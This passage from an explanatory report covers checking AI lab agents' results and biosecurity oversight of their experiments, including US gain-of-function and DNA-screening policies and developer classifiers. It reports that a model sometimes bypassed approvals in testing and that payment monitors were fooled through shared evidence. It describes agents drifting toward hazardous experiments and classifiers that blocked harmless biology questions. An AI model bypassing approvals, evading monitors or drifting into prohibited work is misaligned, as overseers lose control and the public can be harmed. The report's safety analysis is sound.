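Pooling the errors that different models find can still be useful. With the psychology papers, it raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93 out of 100. But if the 11 systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing any given error would have been only about 1 in 6,500, and they all missed seven. Pooling also combines the models' false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

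Giving checkers different evidence is often more promising. In Zubeldia and colleagues' tests on astrophysics papers, the system that always retrieved the cited papers found 47% of planted citation errors, and no other system found more than 27%. Claude found 79% of numerical errors by reading the paper and 91% when it could also run code. Retrieval gave no advantage on machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature in training.

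*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors worked through a shared source of evidence. A rule that counted independent sources instead of votes blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety. In the uptake experiment, two models that read the same agent-written summary would count as one source, so it would be better for one to read the cytometer's original file and the other the robot's log.

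Another easy check is to ask each model about a claim and its opposite in separate sessions. If two models each accept both "the drug raised uptake" and "the drug did not raise uptake", they share an error, which a reviewer can detect without knowing the right answer. But the check misses cases where both models consistently give the same wrong answer.

A laboratory can plant errors to measure how often two checkers still miss the same ones. If it plants 100 errors and each checker misses about 20, an overlap of about four would suggest that the checkers fail independently, while an overlap of 16 would suggest that the second checker adds little. The planted errors should include deletions, since AI reviewers are bad at noticing those.

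People should also check a random sample of the claims that passed, working from the original data and without first seeing the AI checkers' verdicts. If they find no errors in 100 claims, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%, provided they would have recognised an error. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to pick out suspicious claims for review. It worked fairly well on familiar kinds of data but much less well on new ones, so it could supplement a random sample but not replace it.

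Some spot checks should involve the physical samples, because AI checkers that read only files would all miss a mislabelled tube.

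## Who screens what an agent chooses to investigate?

The checks described so far test whether a result is true. In a small part of biology, a true result can be more dangerous than a false one, so someone also has to decide whether an agent should pursue the question. The evidence is mostly government policies, AI developers' descriptions of their own safeguards, and experts' criticisms of the policies. It shows who is supposed to screen an agent's work, but includes much less about how often they succeed.

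### True results that can do harm

Dual-use research is meant to be beneficial, but someone could also use its knowledge, materials or methods to cause serious harm. In 2002, scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) treats this as the event that showed gene synthesis to be a dual-use technology. Private companies then took the first steps to prevent misuse, and in the mid-2000s they developed software to screen orders.

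If an agent finds a way to make a pathogen more harmful, good records can make that result more dangerous. A complete protocol and a successful replication are reasons to trust a finding in most research, but here they also help anyone who wants to use it. A fabricated result would do less damage because it wouldn't work.

An experiment can cause harm if a modified microbe escapes or if someone misuses the published method. An experiment that risks a disastrous escape may not be worth doing, even if nobody publishes it. If the danger is in the information, the experiment may be acceptable, but access to the details should be limited.

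The topic alone doesn't show whether a project is harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

### How a harmless goal can lead to a hazardous experiment

Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to improve a vaccine for farm animals.

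| Agent's plan | Why it seems reasonable |
|---|---|
| Compare how well the vaccine protects against existing strains | This is what the laboratory approved |
| Predict which future strains the vaccine would protect against least | Protection varied between the existing strains |
| Make one of the predicted strains | A prediction needs an experiment to confirm it |

The final plan would create a pathogen that a vaccine doesn't stop, even though the goal never changes and each plan follows sensibly from the last result. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for work like this if the consequences could be serious. Whoever approved the original goal never considered this experiment. The agent could propose it without bad intentions, since testing a prediction with new samples is normally good practice.

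A reviewer who compares each plan only with the previous one could miss a gradual change, because every step is small. It is safer to compare each plan with the original approval and with a list of outcomes that always need review. Even a small risk per revision adds up over a long project. If each revision had a 0.1% chance of leading to a hazardous experiment, the chance over 50 revisions would be about 5%.

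Nobody knows how often agents drift in this way. Human scientists' projects drift too, but scientists usually take weeks to get from one experiment to the next and discuss the results with colleagues in between. An agent in a closed loop could revise its plan several times overnight.

One solution is to limit the experiments the agent can choose from. People can review the whole set once for a level 3 system on King's scale, but a level 4 system needs further reviews because it isn't confined to a fixed set.

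Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who co-founded the laboratory AI company LabOS, recommends telling agents that any action not explicitly in the protocol needs human approval, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN. This is a sensible default, but an agent may not follow it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that in testing, its Mythos 5.1 model could still sometimes bypass approvals. The approval requirement should therefore be built into software the agent can't change, such as the program that passes its commands to the robot.

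### Where people can intervene

| Point of control | Who decides | What they can see | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research goal | Lead scientist, institution and funder | The written proposal | Questions the agent raises later |
| Each revised plan | Whoever supervises the agent | The new plan and the latest results | Gradual change over many revisions |
| The model's safeguards | AI developer | The request and the model's answer | The user's real purpose, and the rest of the project |
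| DNA order | Supplier and its screening service | The sequence and the customer's identity | What the customer will do with the DNA |
| Acceptance of the protocol | Laboratory and its biosafety committee | The organisms, materials and procedure | Work done elsewhere that gives the experiment its purpose |
| Publication | Authors and journal editors | The finished manuscript | Anything the authors have already shared |

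These reviewers look at different evidence, so they are less likely to miss the same problem than six people reading one proposal. But no one sees the finished work until publication, when it's too late to prevent the experiment.

### US rules on goals and revised plans

In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen or toxin new or stronger properties, often to predict how it might evolve or to design vaccines. The order also called for the policy that the government issued in July 2026.

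The new policy bans federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have serious consequences for society. Broadly, the outcomes are making a pathogen more harmful, making it spread or survive better, changing which hosts it can infect, weakening immunity or vaccines against it, helping it resist treatment or detection, making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it, and recreating a pathogen that no longer exists. Earlier US policies relied on lists of pathogens, but this one applies to any microbe or toxin that can cause harm.

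Applications go through several stages.

1. The lead scientist decides whether the work could produce one of these outcomes and confirms the decision in writing.
2. If it could, the scientist and a review group at the institution, with at least five expert members, analyse the risks and benefits.
3. The funding agency checks the scientist's statement and sends proposals that might qualify to a single independent review body for the whole government.
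4. The review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. It can also audit up to a quarter of the cases each year in which scientists said that their work did not qualify.
5. Once the work has started, the scientist has to keep evaluating it. If it may have become prohibited research, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

The last requirement matters most for drift, because it makes the lead scientist responsible for experiments that nobody planned at the start. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report such work can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. A scientist whose agent runs experiments overnight therefore has a strong reason to set limits in advance.

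The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs new forms of microbes or toxins, unless the research involves a foreign entity on a US list of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes making the design in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the policy sets up a government group to monitor AI in biology but doesn't ban using AI in hazardous projects. An agent that only analyses data or designs molecules therefore gets little scrutiny under this policy, although the information it produces could be dangerous.

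The system is still incomplete. The policy gave funding agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, although another passage allows them until mid-January 2027. Institutions have until mid-January to set up their review groups. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review system are in place.

### What AI developers block

A scientist may never notice that an agent's plan has become hazardous, but the company that runs the model can screen every request. Anthropic does this with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems trained to recognise particular kinds of content. When a classifier detects a restricted biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 5, which has less biological capability.

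When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it used a classifier that blocked nearly all biology questions, including many that were almost certainly harmless, because Anthropic's tests had suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. In August 2026, it rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, which reduced biology-related fallbacks to another model by about 85%. The change mostly helped students, doctors and people with everyday health questions. Requests for professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic didn't say how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, so it's hard to tell whether the change made the system less safe.

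Professional biologists can get broader access through vetting. Anthropic sells the same model as Fable for general use and as Mythos for approved users, and Mythos has looser safeguards in those users' own field. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that biologists and chemists without special access are limited to its Opus models, and that the company is developing an access programme for life scientists with the US government. The programme has enrolled its first participants. At release, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newer version as available to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* says that some other projects may also qualify for exemptions from the classifiers.

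OpenAI has a similar arrangement, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is open to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and what they plan to do. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still block anything associated with weapons, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

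Google's 2025 preprint on Co-Scientist describes safeguards that address drift more directly. The system reviews the user's research goal and then each hypothesis, because a safe goal can still produce an unsafe hypothesis. It also monitors the overall direction of the research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability thresholds, including one for help with biological weapons, at which the company is supposed to strengthen its protections.

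These safeguards can also complicate verification, because a different model may finish an analysis that triggers a classifier partway through. In Anthropic's published benchmarks for Fable 5.1, for example, Opus 5 completed the biology tasks on which the safeguards had intervened. A laboratory that wants to know which model produced a result therefore has to log every switch.

### One hazardous request in 10,000

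Even an accurate filter will mostly flag harmless requests, because hazardous ones are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is hazardous, and that a filter catches 99% of hazardous requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag about 100 harmless requests for every hazardous one it caught.

If 100 out of a million requests are hazardous, a filter that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would also flag 9,999 harmless requests. Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged requests (about 1%) would be hazardous.

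It would therefore be a mistake to treat a flag as evidence of bad intent, or to report every flagged user to the authorities. Having a specialist read every flagged request would also be expensive, since it would take about 2,500 hours at 15 minutes per request.

Reviewing in tiers reduces the work. Suppose every flagged request goes to a slower automated check that can look at the whole conversation, and this check keeps the flag on 95% of the hazardous requests and 5% of the harmless ones.

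| | Hazardous | Harmless | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the filter | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Still flagged after the slower check | 94 | 500 | 16% |

Specialists now have 594 requests to read, which takes about 150 hours. They can ask which institution the user works for and what the project is, and pass the few that still worry them to someone with the authority to stop the work. But the system now misses six hazardous requests in 100 instead of one. The slower check will help less than this if it makes the same mistakes as the filter.

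The response at each tier should match the strength of the evidence. Sending a request to a weaker model is a reasonable response to a flag that is wrong 99% of the time, because the user loses little. Closing an account or calling the police should wait until a person has reviewed the case.

Reducing false alarms raises the share of flagged requests that are hazardous more than catching the last few hazardous requests does. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.15% of harmless requests instead of 1%, about 6% of the requests it flagged would be hazardous. Raising its sensitivity from 99% to 100% would leave that share at about 1%.

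False alarms are a particular problem for agents because agents make so many requests. If an agent made 500 harmless biology requests during a project and each had a 1% chance of triggering the filter, the filter would interrupt it five times on average, and fewer than 1% of such projects would finish without an interruption. An agent's requests make more sense together than separately, so a reviewer should see the original goal and the sequence of plans as well as the request that triggered the filter.

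### Orders for synthetic DNA

An agent that designs a new gene or microbe usually needs synthetic DNA to make it. Suppliers can check what the agent orders, whatever the agent or its operator claims about the project.

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a new policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. The policy replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers to certify themselves, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify the customer, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from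 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, will set the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences, and test the screening systems by trying to fool them. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. These machines will have to block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The rules take effect in stages and apply fully from October 2027.

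Customer verification is as important as the sequence check when an agent places orders. If the agent uses a laboratory's account, the supplier sees a respectable customer and may not know that no person has looked at the design. As a simple precaution, the laboratory could name a scientist to approve each order, or at least each new type of sequence. In the aptamer experiments, agents designed about 1,000 strands per round, so approving them one by one would be impractical.

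The main gap in the US policy is that it is tied to federal funding, so it doesn't require private laboratories, companies or individuals to use approved suppliers. Many suppliers may screen everyone anyway, but those with only private customers have little financial reason to. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to all suppliers and to have NIST test screening systems against AI-designed sequences. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bipartisan bill that would require every company selling to US customers to screen, with audits and adversarial tests. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed by researchers, security experts and former White House officials, also calls for compulsory screening and record-keeping.

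王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, written for the Chinese news site ScienceNet, that specialists broadly welcomed the November policy but noted other limits. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, and that scientists can modify organisms without synthesising DNA from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do the work in time.

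The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties for sellers in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025. China's broader Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, classifies biotechnology research by risk, requires approval or registration for medium- and high-risk work, and makes buyers register certain equipment and biological materials so that officials can trace them.

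Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that US rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. This seems plausible for large exporters but less so for suppliers that sell only in their own country.

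### Whether a laboratory accepts the protocol

The laboratory is the last place where someone can stop a hazardous experiment before it starts. Software that checks whether a robot can run a protocol safely doesn't check whether anyone should run it, so the laboratory needs a separate review for that.

US institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) already have biosafety committees for some of this work. The current guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a policy that would cover all biohazards, strengthen the committees and remove some paperwork for low-risk research. A comparison published by NIH (2026) shows that the policy would add unmodified microbes that cause human disease, toxins and prions. Each institution would have to give NIH a written assurance that it will comply, and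 renew the assurance every four years. The proposal was open for comment until October 19.

The July policy has no separate provisions for remote and automated laboratories. It applies to those that take federal life sciences funding, and it "strongly" encourages others to adopt equivalent oversight but doesn't require it. A private company's agent could therefore send a protocol to a commercial cloud laboratory without either the company or the laboratory falling under the federal rules. Anthropic has previewed a Model Hardware Standard for letting Claude operate laboratory equipment safely, but a developer's technical standard doesn't determine which experiments a laboratory should accept.

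A cloud laboratory could reasonably require the name of a responsible scientist, a description of every organism and DNA sequence involved, and the purpose of the work. It could then approve a range of experiments and have its software hold anything outside that range for a person to review. This would let an agent vary doses or timings overnight without being able to introduce a new organism. The laboratory would still have trouble spotting a project split among several laboratories, because each would see only its own part.

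Cong thinks an AI system is relatively unlikely to physically produce a dangerous virus by itself, since it would need human help at several stages. That need for help is less reassuring in the case of drift, where people may carry out each step because the agent's explanation sounds reasonable.

### Publication

Journals have the least formal role under the US policy, which suggests that editors consider stricter reviews for manuscripts on research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work. Authors have to describe their precautions and the status of their institution's review only if the journal asks. For projects that went through federal review, the plan for reducing risks can also include telling the publisher before submission.

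An editor can ask authors to remove details from a manuscript, but the agent's code, traces and abandoned attempts may contain the same details. A laboratory that posts these records automatically could release the details before any editor has read the paper. Any review of the paper should therefore also cover these records, and should happen before the laboratory posts them.

### Blocked research and unclear responsibility

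Many scientists think the US government has gone too far. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology said stopping research in the policy's categories would impede the country's response to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wants investment in safe facilities and training instead.

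Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report. Gronvall thinks it will discourage infectious disease research in general. The report also describes 40 projects on hold since 2025. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some involve antibodies with no direct connection to a modified pathogen.

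The government replies that the policy doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products, and that research with only the potential to become dangerous can go ahead after review. The policy's wording supports this, but the definition depends on whether the consequences could be "significant", and a scientist can't easily predict how a reviewer will interpret that word. The policy counts an outcome as a real possibility if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", which also leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Published examples of approved and rejected projects would help, and would give agents' operators something concrete to build into their software.

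AI developers' restrictions cause similar problems. A biologist may find that the best available model won't help with ordinary drug development. Vetted access is a good solution for established institutions, but a small laboratory or one outside the US may wait much longer for approval. Developers could make this fairer by publishing their criteria and decision times and by letting applicants appeal.

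Uneven coverage is a more serious objection, because strict rules for some people may just burden the most responsible ones. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology criticized the DNA policy for covering only researchers with federal funding, but still thought it would make misuse harder. He seems right, because incomplete screening can still stop careless projects and less determined people, and it creates the standards and tools that a wider law would need.

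It is also unclear who is responsible when several organisations each handle part of an agent's work. Responsibility is fairly clear in federally funded research, because the policy assigns it to the lead scientist and the institution, and an agent can't sign the required statements for them. But when a private company uses one developer's model, another company's DNA and a third company's robots, each company could assume that someone else has reviewed the whole project. A contract could solve much of this by naming a person who must approve changes to the goal and whom any of the companies can contact to stop the work.

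### Open records and restricted records

Verification works best when anyone can inspect the samples, data, code and trace behind a claim, but security sometimes requires keeping those records from most people. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, face this conflict in DNA screening. Their goals for 2030 include having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers. They also want policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a malicious buyer can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. A public audit of every supplier would help researchers who study screening, but it would also help a malicious buyer identify those suppliers.

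For most agents' findings, openness does not really conflict with security. Publishing the full record of the debris-uptake experiment, for example, would help other scientists without creating a new danger. Restricting such records because they involve biology would hide ordinary errors and could let a laboratory use security as an excuse to conceal abandoned analyses.

For hazardous work, a laboratory can give the full record to vetted reviewers and publish only a summary. The reviewers could rerun the analysis, check that the controls worked, and look for results that the laboratory left out. If an outside body held the hashes and run numbers, the reviewers could also confirm that the record was complete and unaltered. They could then publish their checks and conclusions without revealing the laboratory's methods.

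This is a reasonable compromise, but it verifies results less well than open publication. A small group of reviewers will miss errors that the wider scientific community might find, and outsiders can't check the reviewers' work. Reviewers may also know the laboratory's scientists personally, since few people have the right expertise. The July policy requires its review bodies to exclude members with conflicts of interest, and reviewers of agents' findings should meet the same standard. Including at least one reviewer from another field, such as a statistician, would also help.

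Reviewers may also have trouble getting AI help, because a model that refuses to assist with hazardous research may refuse to audit it too, or the developer's system may send the request to a weaker model. Developers' access programmes should therefore cover reviewers as well as the scientists who run the experiments.

Restricted review also can't replicate a finding. Another laboratory would have to repeat the hazardous experiment, which creates a second chance of an accident and trains more people in the method. Sometimes scientists can test the underlying explanation with a harmless substitute, such as a single protein or a weakened microbe. If they can't, it may be better to leave the finding unconfirmed than to repeat the experiment.
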